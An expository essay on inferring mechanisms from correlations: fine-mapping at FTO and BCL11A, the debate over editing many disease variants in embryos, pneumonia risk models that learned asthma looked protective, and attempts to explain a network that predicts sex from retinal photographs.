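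Despite these disputes, there is strong evidence that the variants act mainly through genes other than *FTO*, which *The importance of considering regulatory domains* describes as a bystander. A drug against the FTO protein would have left the overactive *IRX* genes unchanged. It might still have reduced weight, as lowering *Fto* does in mice, but through a different mechanism with its own side effects. The human association would not have been evidence that the drug would work.

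Someone could have edited the causal letter without knowing about *IRX3*, *IRX5* or ARID5B, but they would have had to pick the right letter out of 89.

### Fine-mapping: which neighbour is causal?

*Fine-mapping* estimates the probability that each variant in an associated region is causal. In the simplest version, researchers assume that the region contains exactly one causal variant and that every candidate is equally likely before they look at the data. They then divide the probability among the candidates according to how strongly each is associated with the trait. For variants of similar frequency, this is approximately:

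probability for variant i = exp(zᵢ² / 2) ÷ (sum of exp(z² / 2) over all the candidates)

Here z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so a larger z means a stronger association. The exponential turns small differences in z into large differences in probability. If two variants have z values of 6.0 and 5.0, the first gets over 99% of the probability.

Close neighbours rarely differ that much. If the causal variant has a z of 6, a neighbour whose correlation with it is r will have a z of about 6r. The table shows the probability assigned to the causal variant if it had ten such neighbours, ignoring random error. Quadrupling the number of participants doubles z from 6 to 12.

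| Correlation with each neighbour | Probability at z = 6 | Probability at z = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 13% | 30% |
| 1.00 | 9% | 9% |

More data can help distinguish a causal variant from its neighbours only if they are imperfectly correlated. At *FTO*, rs1421085 is perfectly correlated across several populations with the variant that had the strongest reported association. A larger study of the same populations could not have separated the two, so Claussnitzer and colleagues needed evidence from outside the association data.

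Fine-mapping can use such evidence by giving candidates different starting probabilities. A variant inside an enhancer that is active in a relevant tissue can start with a higher probability than one in inactive DNA. Data from people of different ancestries can also help, because the correlations between neighbouring variants differ between populations. The result is often still a *credible set*, a list of variants that together have, say, a 95% probability of including the causal one.

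### *BCL11A* and the design of Casgevy

Sickle cell disease results from a single changed letter in the gene for one of the chains of adult haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The altered haemoglobin clumps together and deforms red blood cells, which then block small vessels. In beta-thalassaemia, a related disease, the body makes too little of the same chain. Before birth, people make fetal haemoglobin, which contains a different chain in its place. Production mostly stops in infancy, but patients who keep making some fetal haemoglobin tend to have milder disease.

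Geneticists therefore ran association studies on the amount of fetal haemoglobin in adults' blood, and found variants in the gene *BCL11A*. In 2008, Uda and colleagues also linked these variants to milder beta-thalassaemia. This time the variants did act through the nearest gene. When biologists reduced *BCL11A* activity in the cells that develop into red blood cells, the cells made more fetal haemoglobin, because the gene's protein is a repressor that switches fetal haemoglobin off.

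Removing the repressor from the whole body would be dangerous because the developing brain and the immune system need it. Researchers found a safer target from the location of the variants, which lie in an enhancer that drives *BCL11A* in red-cell precursors. Deleting this enhancer lowers the gene's activity in those cells but not in immune cells.

The treatment Casgevy disables this enhancer. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells, and technicians cut the enhancer with CRISPR in a laboratory. The patient then has chemotherapy to make room in the bone marrow, and receives the edited cells back. The UK approved Casgevy in November 2023, and the US followed. Its design relies on knowledge of the mechanism at several points:

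| What researchers knew | What it allowed them to do |
|---|---|
| Fetal haemoglobin can do the work of the adult kind | Treat two diseases with one edit and leave the original mutations in place |
| BCL11A represses fetal haemoglobin | Disable a piece of DNA with a simple cut instead of rewriting a letter exactly |
| The enhancer acts in red-cell precursors | Lower BCL11A there and preserve it in other tissues |
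| Red blood cells come from stem cells in the bone marrow | Edit the cells outside the body and check them before returning them |
| The body makes red blood cells throughout life | Treat patients years after they stopped making much fetal haemoglobin |

The edit also has a much larger effect on fetal haemoglobin than the common variant at *BCL11A*, as Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Heritable polygenic editing*. The natural variant only weakens the enhancer. Someone who knew nothing about the mechanism and copied the favourable letter into patients would have obtained only the smaller effect.

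### "Black Box Biology" and its critics

Casgevy took about fifteen years to get from the association studies to approval, and a disease with hundreds of associated variants would require repeating that work many times. In *Black Box Biology* (2023), the pseudonymous writer GeneSmith argues that medicine should stop waiting for this work, writing, "You don't need to understand the mechanism of action." The essay cites a study of 180,000 people with diabetes that found 237 locations in the genome associated with the disease. GeneSmith proposes editing all of them and expects that this could make a person's risk of diabetes negligible.

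GeneSmith compares conventional genetics to building a neural network by setting each parameter by hand. The comparison leaves out that a training program measures the network's error after each small adjustment and uses that error to determine the next one. Doctors who edited 237 letters of an embryo's DNA, however, would wait decades to find out whether the person developed diabetes.

One commenter on the essay objected that association "is uninformative about interventions", because DNA and living conditions vary together. Another imagined a group of British schoolchildren who share certain variants and whose schools happen to teach terrible eating habits. An association study would link all the shared variants to diabetes, including harmless ones and some that protect against it.

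GeneSmith answered that researchers can check the results in siblings, use fine-mapping, and then prioritize edits by effect size multiplied by the probability that the variant is causal. This answers the schools example well, and within-family results like those for height and schooling show that the first commenter's claim was too strong.

But a sibling comparison cannot show which of 89 neighbouring letters is causal. Fine-mapping can help with that, within the limits described above. A sibling study large enough to test a whole polygenic score is also usually much too small to test one variant that changes the risk of diabetes by a fraction of a percent. For most of the 237 locations, an editor would be relying on the edits to work on average. If each chosen letter had a 30% chance of being causal, the edits together would produce about 30% of the hoped-for effect, and most of them would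 do nothing useful.

#### Genomes that nobody has had

A more serious objection is that editing all 237 locations would produce a genome unlike any researchers have observed. The commenter who raised it compared the body to a control system operating outside the conditions it was tested in.

If we assume for simplicity that the risk letter at each location has a frequency of 50% and that all the effects are equal, people carry 237 risk letters on average, with a standard deviation of about 10.9. Removing all of them would put a person nearly 22 standard deviations (237 / 10.9) below the mean. A study of a million people would probably include nobody more than about five standard deviations below it.

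Polygenic scores add up the effects of many variants, and they predict well among people within a few standard deviations of the average, where even a curved relationship can look straight. That accuracy doesn't show that the effects of many edits would also add up. Suppose that many of the variants that protect against diabetes slightly increase the release of insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Within the usual range, people with more of these variants would have less diabetes. Someone with all of them might have dangerously low blood sugar, and the association study would not reveal this because it would include no such person.

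GeneSmith had already suggested a narrower version of the proposal when an earlier commenter asked whether stacking many variants could do harm. GeneSmith answered that editing for one disease would probably be safe if the result stayed "within roughly the normal human range" of disease risk. The commenter who made the control-system comparison thought this more correct than editing all 237 locations. It is also much easier to defend, because people with such scores already exist for researchers to study. In the simplified example, removing about 33 risk letters would give an average person the score of the lowest-risk one in 740 people.

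GeneSmith also argued that each target variant already occurs in at least 1% of some population, so the worst outcome would be the sum of the variants' separate harms. A commenter pointed out that this assumes the variants don't interact. If each variant occurs in 1% of people, about one person in 10,000 has any given pair, and one in a million has any given three. Databases can show that each variant is harmless on its own, but they contain little or no evidence about large combinations.

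Side effects on other traits are a related worry. One commenter imagined a variant that protects against diabetes by making food taste bad. GeneSmith replied that people with a low genetic risk of diabetes do not have noticeably worse lives in other respects, and that variants with several effects often lower the risk of several diseases at once. This is reassuring about variation within the usual range, but selecting dairy cattle for milk, a much gentler intervention than editing many variants, still reduced their fertility.

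#### Which cells, and when

An adult has trillions of cells, and an edit helps only if it reaches the right ones. Commenters noted that Casgevy's developers could take the relevant cells out of the body because they knew where haemoglobin is made. One suggested that editing the pancreas might reduce diabetes considerably, but said that choosing the pancreas already uses knowledge of the mechanism. GeneSmith replied that an edit needs to reach only a large enough fraction of cells, but agreed that delivery will be hard.

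A gene may affect a trait by shaping an organ before birth and then become inactive, in which case editing it in an adult does nothing. A commenter gave intelligence as a likely example. GeneSmith suggested using gene activity data from the brain tissue of people of different ages to identify genes that are most active in adulthood, but knew of no animal experiments that had tested how well this works.

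Editing an embryo at the one-cell stage avoids both difficulties, because every later cell can inherit the change. But the person cannot consent, doctors cannot stop the treatment if something goes wrong, and the person's children can inherit the change.

### How ten edits could nearly eliminate diabetes on paper

Visscher and colleagues calculated what embryo editing might achieve if the technology worked. For each of five diseases, they took up to ten strongly associated variants, assumed all were causal, and estimated the share of people who would develop the disease if they had two copies of the protective letter at every variant.

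| Disease | Lifetime prevalence without editing | With ten edited locations |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

The calculation uses the *liability-threshold model*. It assumes that each person has a liability to a disease, the sum of many genetic and environmental influences, which follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. People whose liability exceeds a threshold t get the disease. Editing lowers the average liability:

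prevalence after editing = 1 − Φ(t + shift)

shift = sum of 2pβ over the edited variants

Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. The risk letter has frequency p, so people carry 2p copies on average, and each copy adds β to their liability.

For type 2 diabetes, a prevalence of 10% puts the threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. For only 0.2% of people to exceed it, the threshold has to be 2.88 standard deviations above the new mean. The ten edits must therefore lower liability by 2.88 − 1.28 = 1.60 standard deviations.

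If only half of that shift is real, the threshold is 1.28 + 0.80 = 2.08 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.9% of people get diabetes. The same arithmetic gives the results for other fractions:

| Share of the shift that is real | Shift | Prevalence of diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.60 | 0.2% |
| 75% | 1.20 | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.9% |
| 25% | 0.40 | 4.6% |
| 0% | 0 | 10% |

If editing produces only half the predicted shift, diabetes prevalence is more than nine times the headline figure of 0.2%, but still less than a fifth of the prevalence without editing. The claim that editing could reduce diabetes therefore holds even with large errors in the estimated effects, but the 0.2% figure depends on accurate estimates. The table covers only errors that weaken the benefit, not any harm the edits might do.

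Ten variants can achieve this much, even though polygenic scores need thousands to predict well, because Visscher and colleagues favoured variants whose protective letters are rare. In an invented example, each of ten variants has a risk letter with a frequency of 98% that adds 0.08 to liability per copy. Editing all ten would lower average liability by 10 × 2 × 0.98 × 0.08 ≈ 1.57, almost the whole amount required. But because nearly everyone already has the risk letters, the ten variants together account for only about 0.25% of the differences in liability between people, so they would be nearly useless for predicting who gets diabetes.

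This also makes the extrapolation more extreme. Only one person in 2,500 would have two copies of the protective letter at one such location, and effectively nobody would have two copies at all ten. The model assumes that two copies protect twice as much as one and that ten locations protect ten times as much as one. Visscher and colleagues warn that rare variants with large effects may interact harmfully when a person has two copies.

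For Alzheimer's disease, they estimate that one person in two billion naturally has all ten protective variants, so a few such people may be alive today. They suggest that editors could use only combinations that already exist. For LDL cholesterol, by contrast, editing only five locations would in theory lower the average by about five standard deviations, to far below the level of almost anyone now living.

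### What the model assumes

Visscher and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a lot. They note that very few causal variants for common diseases are known with certainty, and they calculated what would happen if some of the chosen variants were wrong. For coronary artery disease, misidentifying the two most important variants would shrink the predicted reduction in prevalence from 32-fold to about 9.5-fold.

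They also considered how a changing environment could alter genetic effects. If a disease's future genetic influences have a correlation of only 0.5 with today's, the shift in liability is halved. For diabetes, this gives the same 1.9% as before. The effects could also depend on a person's other genes, which would weaken the benefit in much the same way.

The possible harms are harder to calculate. Accidental changes elsewhere in the genome could reduce health and fertility, and a large change in a trait may be harmful in itself if evolution has kept that trait near an intermediate value. Variants also affect several traits, sometimes through different tissues at different ages. The researchers say it is very difficult to predict how new combinations of variants would affect development before birth.

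They see a possible alternative in treatments like Casgevy, which produces a large effect by editing a single regulatory element. Fewer edits would mean fewer chances of harm. But they acknowledge that this approach requires more biological knowledge than identifying a causal variant does, because researchers must also know which gene the variant acts on.

*Nature* published the model alongside "Embryo editing for disease is unsafe and unproven", a response in which Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell argued that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* criticised the journal for publishing the model. It objected that Visscher and colleagues treat eugenics as a matter of state coercion, which lets them set aside the concern when parents make the choice. It also noted that scores of countries prohibit using edited embryos to have children.

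The model supports a different social objection, that inequality in disease risk would rise if only a small share of the population had edited genomes. Inequality would fall below today's level only once more than half of people had them. Visscher and colleagues think such wide use is unlikely because embryo editing requires in vitro fertilisation.

### What editors could do by 2026

Visscher and colleagues estimated that it might be about 30 years before anyone could edit tens or hundreds of causal variants in an embryo. Engineered versions of CRISPR had already made dozens of edits in one cell, and GeneSmith cites an experiment that made 50 changes simultaneously, although in a type of cell that is easier to edit than most. Accurate editing is much harder in an embryo because it starts as one cell, and technicians can't discard the failures and keep the rest as they can with blood cells.

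Standard CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA, and human embryos often fail to repair such breaks. In earlier experiments at Columbia University, embryos edited this way lost large parts of chromosomes and sometimes whole ones. *Base editors* are gentler because they replace one DNA letter with another without deliberately cutting both strands.

In September 2026, a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia published tests of base editing in one-cell human embryos. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of "Precise" Gene Editing in Human Embryos* reports that the team targeted *PCSK9*, which affects cholesterol, and *HBG1* and *HBG2*, which code for the fetal haemoglobin chain. In some experiments, every cell of the resulting embryo had the intended change, and the embryo appeared to develop normally over the six or seven days the team followed it.

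Other embryos lost large pieces of chromosomes, though less often than with standard CRISPR. The editor also kept changing other sites as the embryo grew, including some near the target, so different cells ended up with different DNA. High levels of some editors stopped development. Egli concluded that the method is not safe for clinical use.

An early version of the work had already appeared without peer review, and news reports praised its "startling precision". The Hastings Center's *Off Target* argued that such coverage made embryo editing seem safer and more inevitable than the evidence justified. The published results cover three well-studied genes. The diabetes calculation needs accurate edits at ten locations, on both copies of each chromosome, and GeneSmith's original proposal needs them at 237.

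## Pneumonia risk and retinal photographs: two medical predictors

Like a gene editor, a doctor who chooses a treatment based on a forecast may change the conditions that made the forecast accurate. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They decided not to use the most accurate one, a neural network, after a simpler model showed that patients with asthma were less likely to die in the data. Two decades later, researchers at Google trained a network that could tell men from women in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye specialists had not known this was possible, and they still only partly understand what the network detects.

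### Which pneumonia patients could go home?

Pneumonia put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987. Many had mild cases and could have recovered more cheaply and comfortably at home if doctors had been able to identify them. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods for doing so. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals, with 46 findings for each, such as age, blood pressure and signs on a chest X-ray. About 11% of the patients died.

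The researchers fitted each model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The neural network had about 600 adjustable weights and took a day to train. The smallest model used nine findings and ten numbers and could be printed on a card.

Overall accuracy would have been a poor way to compare them. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) applied a program that learns if-then rules to the same patients. When the program treated both kinds of error as equally bad, its rules were right 90% of the time, but they labelled nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. When it counted a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm, accuracy fell to 45%. The rules then labelled 1,521 patients low-risk, of whom 15 died, matching the 1% death rate the doctors on the project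 had asked for.

Cooper and colleagues therefore counted the deaths among the patients each model rated most likely to survive. For every model, when this group included about 30% of all patients, fewer than 1.5% of the group died. Across all the group sizes they examined, the eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of one another.

All of this was a success when judged by a held-out test. But the researchers wanted to know which patients would be safe at home, and every patient in the data had been treated in hospital. They explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

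### Asthma and the risk of death

That assumption did not hold for asthma patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team asked its doctors about the rule. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said that the pattern was probably real. Hospitals tended to admit such patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner.

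The forecast was right for the patients in the data and for future patients treated the same way. An insurer estimating next year's deaths should use it as it stands, as Caruana points out. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs a different quantity. The model estimates the first of these, and the decision depends on the other two:

- the risk of death given the patient's findings and the usual care
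- the risk of death given the same findings if the patient is sent home
- the risk of death given the same findings if the patient is admitted

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with prompt intensive care and 20% would die at home, while patients without asthma have an 11% risk in hospital and 13% at home. A model fitted to hospital records would rank the asthma patients as the safest. A hospital that used this ranking to decide admissions would send them home first, although admission lowers their risk by 15 percentage points and that of the other patients by only 2. More hospital records would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not show the risk at home.

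The doctors' explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it on these patients. The 46 findings did not include whether a patient went to intensive care. Some evidence from other diseases suggests that the level of care may not fully explain the lower risk of death among people with asthma. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed people in intensive care with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All of them were in intensive care, so admission can't explain the difference. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, which pooled Spanish studies of COVID-19, found that the odds of death among hospital patients were 27% lower for those with asthma.

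These are different illnesses, treated decades later, and the asthma patients may have differed in age or medication. Still, the hospital data can't establish the 2015 claim by Caruana and colleagues that asthma patients "have much higher risk (if not hospitalized)". The case for caution doesn't depend on that claim, because if the doctors were even partly right, sending these patients home based on the model's predictions would have killed some of them.

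The team could have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they dropped it because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get unusually intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also picked up the asthma pattern, but someone could correct that by changing a single weight.

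### A model drawn as a set of graphs

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a *generalised additive model*. Logistic regression multiplies each finding by a fixed weight, so the estimated risk can only rise or fall steadily with age. An additive model replaces the weight with a curve:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Each x is one finding, and each f is a curve that the training procedure fits to the data. β₀ sets the average risk. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of death divided by the chance of survival, so adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Because the model adds the curves up, a person can see everything a finding contributes by looking at its curve alone.

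The researchers built the curves from many small decision trees and averaged the results over 100 resampled versions of the data, which also showed how uncertain each curve was. They then added a term fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for each of ten pairs of findings, chosen from a possible 1,035. A person can still read such a term as a coloured grid. In the grid for age and cancer, for instance, cancer raises the risk most in the youngest adults.

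A prediction takes a few lines of arithmetic. An average risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.20. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. A patient with both and otherwise average findings therefore has log-odds of −0.85, or a 30% risk. If asthma contributed −0.3 (an invented figure), the same patient with asthma would have a 24% risk. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero, which returns the risk to 30%.

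Using a model with readable curves did not reduce accuracy. The table gives the AUC for predicting pneumonia deaths and for predicting which of about 100,000 hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days.

| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
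| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a sum of many small models) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

This comparison omits the old neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that it had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients, which would put it level with the best additive model. On another pneumonia dataset, its lead over logistic regression had been much larger, 0.86 to 0.77.

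The asthma pattern appeared again, along with others that were not in the rules. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, and Caruana later added heart disease. He thinks the 1990s network had probably learned these patterns too. If the team had corrected only the asthma pattern before using the network, the others would have remained.

Some of the graphs mainly reflected how hospitals kept records. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, where no patient had a recorded value because the database stored both normal and unmeasured values as zero. The risk also jumped at about age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump. They suggest that the second might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but say it could equally be an artefact of the model.

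In each of these cases the graph showed a pattern, and someone who knew about hospitals had to suggest an explanation. The asthma term would look the same whether asthma protected the lungs or got people to a doctor quickly. The researchers say that their models rest on correlation, and that the curves would change if they added or removed other findings.

Repairing the model also requires knowledge from outside the data. Deleting asthma from the records before training would not work well, because the model could partly reconstruct it from related findings such as wheezing. Caruana recommends keeping such variables in and then editing their terms. But the editor can't work out from the data how far to raise the asthma term, and the other curves are still based on patients who were all in hospital.

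The readmission model is harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study every graph. The researchers therefore listed the terms that contributed most to each patient's score. One high-risk patient had been admitted 19 times in the past year, and another had received several chemotherapy drugs. A doctor can check such a list quickly, but it would not reveal a bad pattern that affects other patients.

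### When good accuracy hides harm

A hospital might try to catch such problems by using a model and monitoring its accuracy. That would probably have worked for pneumonia, but only because more asthma patients would have died after the hospital sent them home as low-risk, which would have lowered the AUC.

In other situations the AUC rises as patients are harmed. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with terminal cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. A model predicts correctly that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. Here is the example with invented survival rates and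 equal numbers of both kinds of patient:

| | Six-month survival, slow tumours | Six-month survival, fast tumours | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.65 |
| Only slow tumours treated | 70% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 |

The patients' death rate rises by ten percentage points, yet the model appears more accurate. A model's accuracy can also drop because its predictions helped patients. If doctors give an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one, so the predictions turn out to be less accurate.

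van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no finding and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Within it, they also show that a model can't be both useful for choosing treatments and well calibrated before and after its introduction. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk do have the outcome.) If its probabilities are still right afterwards, its use has changed nobody's outcome. The real world is messier, but the practical lesson carries over. A hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without the model, and accuracy can't stand in for that comparison.

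Cooper and colleagues had proposed such a comparison in 1997. They thought it unethical to send pneumonia patients home at random, since some would be severely ill. Instead, they suggested randomly choosing which doctors would see the model's predictions, then checking whether those doctors' patients did at least as well as other doctors' patients and whether more of them stayed at home.

### Telling men from women by the retina

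The pneumonia models used findings that doctors already understood, but a network trained on photographs may rely on details that nobody has named. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google published a network that predicted several facts about people from retinal photographs. They trained it on images from about 284,000 patients and tested it on about 13,000 others. It estimated age with an average error of just over three years. Its AUC for predicting a major cardiac event within five years was 0.70, similar to that of an existing risk calculator that needs a blood test.

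The network predicted sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97. Clinics don't need this prediction, since patients' sex is already in their records, but it is a good test of interpretability. The correct answer is known for nearly every image, the network almost always ranks a man's eye as more likely to be male than a woman's, and specialists who had spent their careers looking at retinas could not tell the sexes apart.

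Nobody knew which details of the image the network used, or why those details differ between men and women. It was also possible that the network used nothing biological.

### Beans, beer and hospital scanners

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed that researchers should take that possibility seriously. They trained networks on knee X-rays from a large American study of arthritis to predict whether patients avoided refried beans, and whether they avoided beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, although nobody believes that a knee contains this information.

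Neither figure is high, but both are well above chance, and researchers have announced new medical signals based on similar results. The networks were using cues that correlate with diet, such as the clinic where a patient was X-rayed. Clinics serve different populations, and their different equipment leaves traces in the image. Hill and colleagues found that they could not simply remove these traces, because when they blocked one cue, a network could use another.

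Such cues can also inflate the results for a real disease. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so a network could do well by recognising where an image came from. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two systems and 0.82 on images from a third.

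A held-out test from the same hospitals can't detect this, just as it can't detect a polygenic score that partly identifies where people grew up. Images from elsewhere are a better check. In 2021, Edward Korot and colleagues trained another network to predict sex from UK Biobank retinal photographs and tested it on 252 images from a specialist eye hospital. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. This loss is substantial, but guessing would give about 50%, so most of the signal did not depend on the original cameras or clinics.

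### How a saliency map is made

To find what a network uses, researchers usually start with *feature attribution*, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. The simplest version uses the gradient. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe the idea: if a small change in one part of the input causes a big change in the output, that part is important. For an image, the computer calculates

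importance of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

where S is the network's score for, say, "male" and xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel. Doing this for every pixel and colouring the largest values produces a saliency map. The same calculation works for letters of DNA.

Gradients can miss features that determine a score. Suppose a network adds the brightness of two spots but caps the score at 1, so S = min(1, x₁ + x₂), and both spots have a brightness of 1. Dimming either spot slightly leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the map is blank, even though the score comes entirely from those spots. A method called *integrated gradients* avoids this by starting from a blank image, brightening it gradually and averaging the gradient along the way. In this example, it assigns each spot half of the score.

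Other methods change the calculation. *Grad-CAM* uses the network's late layers, which gives a blurry map of broad regions. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative signals as it works back through the network, and produces crisp pictures that emphasize objects' outlines.

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these crisp, convincing-looking maps explain a network's behaviour. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that does explain the network's behaviour ought to change completely. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its examples, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

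Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's later layers. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without any training. A doctor who sees a blood vessel neatly outlined could easily conclude that the network relies on it, but the method would have outlined the vessel whether or not the network did.

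A map must pass these tests to be trustworthy, but it can depend on the network's weights and still mislead. In 2021, Nishanth Arun and colleagues applied eight saliency methods to chest X-rays. Their checks included whether the maps highlighted the diseased area and whether a retrained network produced similar maps. Every method failed at least one check.

Building the explanation into the network doesn't guarantee a better one. Some networks contain an *attention* layer, which gives explicit weights to different parts of its input, and researchers have often read these weights as a measure of importance. Madsen and colleagues explain that in networks that process text, earlier layers may have mixed the information before it reaches the attention layer, so a high weight at one position doesn't necessarily mean that the word there mattered. They report that many designs meant to be readable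 from the start have turned out not to give faithful explanations, meaning ones that match what the model does.

### From a highlighted region to a measured difference

Poplin and colleagues made their own heat maps with an attention method. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels, among other areas. The maps showed ophthalmologists where to look, but not whether the disc mattered for its size, colour or shape, or for the vessels crossing it.

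Later studies narrowed down where in the image the signal lies. Korot and colleagues' network predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes in the outside hospital's images but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. The fovea therefore probably carries part of the signal, although disease could also disrupt the prediction in other ways. Indu Ilanchezian and colleagues, also in 2021, used a network that scores small patches of the image separately and averages the results. It did as well as a standard network, so the signal must be present in local details and doesn't depend on the eye's overall layout. Patches from the optic disc mostly counted towards "male" and patches from around the fovea towards "female".

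In 2020, Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues had instead measured features that people can define, such as the shape of the optic disc and the angles of the main vessels, in 112 healthy young adults. A regression on these measurements reached an AUC of about 0.78.

The most careful attempt to turn a network's maps into knowledge about eyes came from Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruç and colleagues in 2023. They trained a network to predict sex, studied its saliency maps and wrote down 14 specific guesses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Then they set the network aside and measured those features directly in a new set of images. Nine of the 14 differences appeared. They measured the nine again in a third set, and five held up. In men's eyes:

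- the network of blood vessels was longer
- it had more branches
- it had more branching points
- vessels covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina
- the area around the optic disc was darker

The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance, or than people without medical expertise, at telling men's eyes from women's. Afterwards they did much better.

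This is knowledge about the world that began with an opaque model. It does not depend on whether the saliency maps were faithful, because the maps only supplied guesses, and nine of the 14 failed at one stage or the other. Madsen and colleagues make a similar point about drug discovery, where an unreliable explanation is tolerable because an experiment will check it.

It is less clear how much of the network's signal these features account for. The nearest thing to an estimate is the gap between Yamashita's 0.78 and Poplin's 0.97, which means that the measured features misrank about 22% of man–woman pairs and the network misranks 3%. But the two studies used very different people, and Yamashita's had only 112 of them. A better test would measure all the known features in the images used to test a network, then compare the network's accuracy with that of a simple model built from those features.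 That test still wouldn't show what causes the differences. Hormones might affect how vessels develop, for example, but photographs of adults can't show whether they do.

### London and Rudin on opaque models in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics hold opaque models to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation. They were right to prescribe these drugs because patients who took them did better. Theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to adopt treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London concludes that regulators should ask for careful evidence that a system works for a defined task, and that insisting on explanations could lead to avoidable deaths if it makes systems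 less accurate.

Cynthia Rudin published her best-known case for readable models the same year. She denies that such models usually have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements. She also thinks explanations added to an opaque model afterwards are inherently unreliable, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. In her view, saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, a photograph's map of the evidence for a husky looks much like its map of the evidence for a flute.

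Rudin's argument is stronger for pneumonia. The inputs were meaningful measurements, the additive model matched or beat the opaque ones, and the readable rules exposed a danger before any patient was sent home. London's standard would also have kept the network out of use, since good predictions for hospital patients are not evidence that admission decisions improve. But meeting his standard would have required a trial, which can detect a harmful pattern only after it has harmed patients. The trial might miss the pattern entirely if asthma patients were a small share of those enrolled and the others did slightly better than before.

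The doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. They would probably have accepted a harmful pattern that matched their expectations, even though they could read the model. London is right that a readable model can also lead people to mistake a correlation for a cause.

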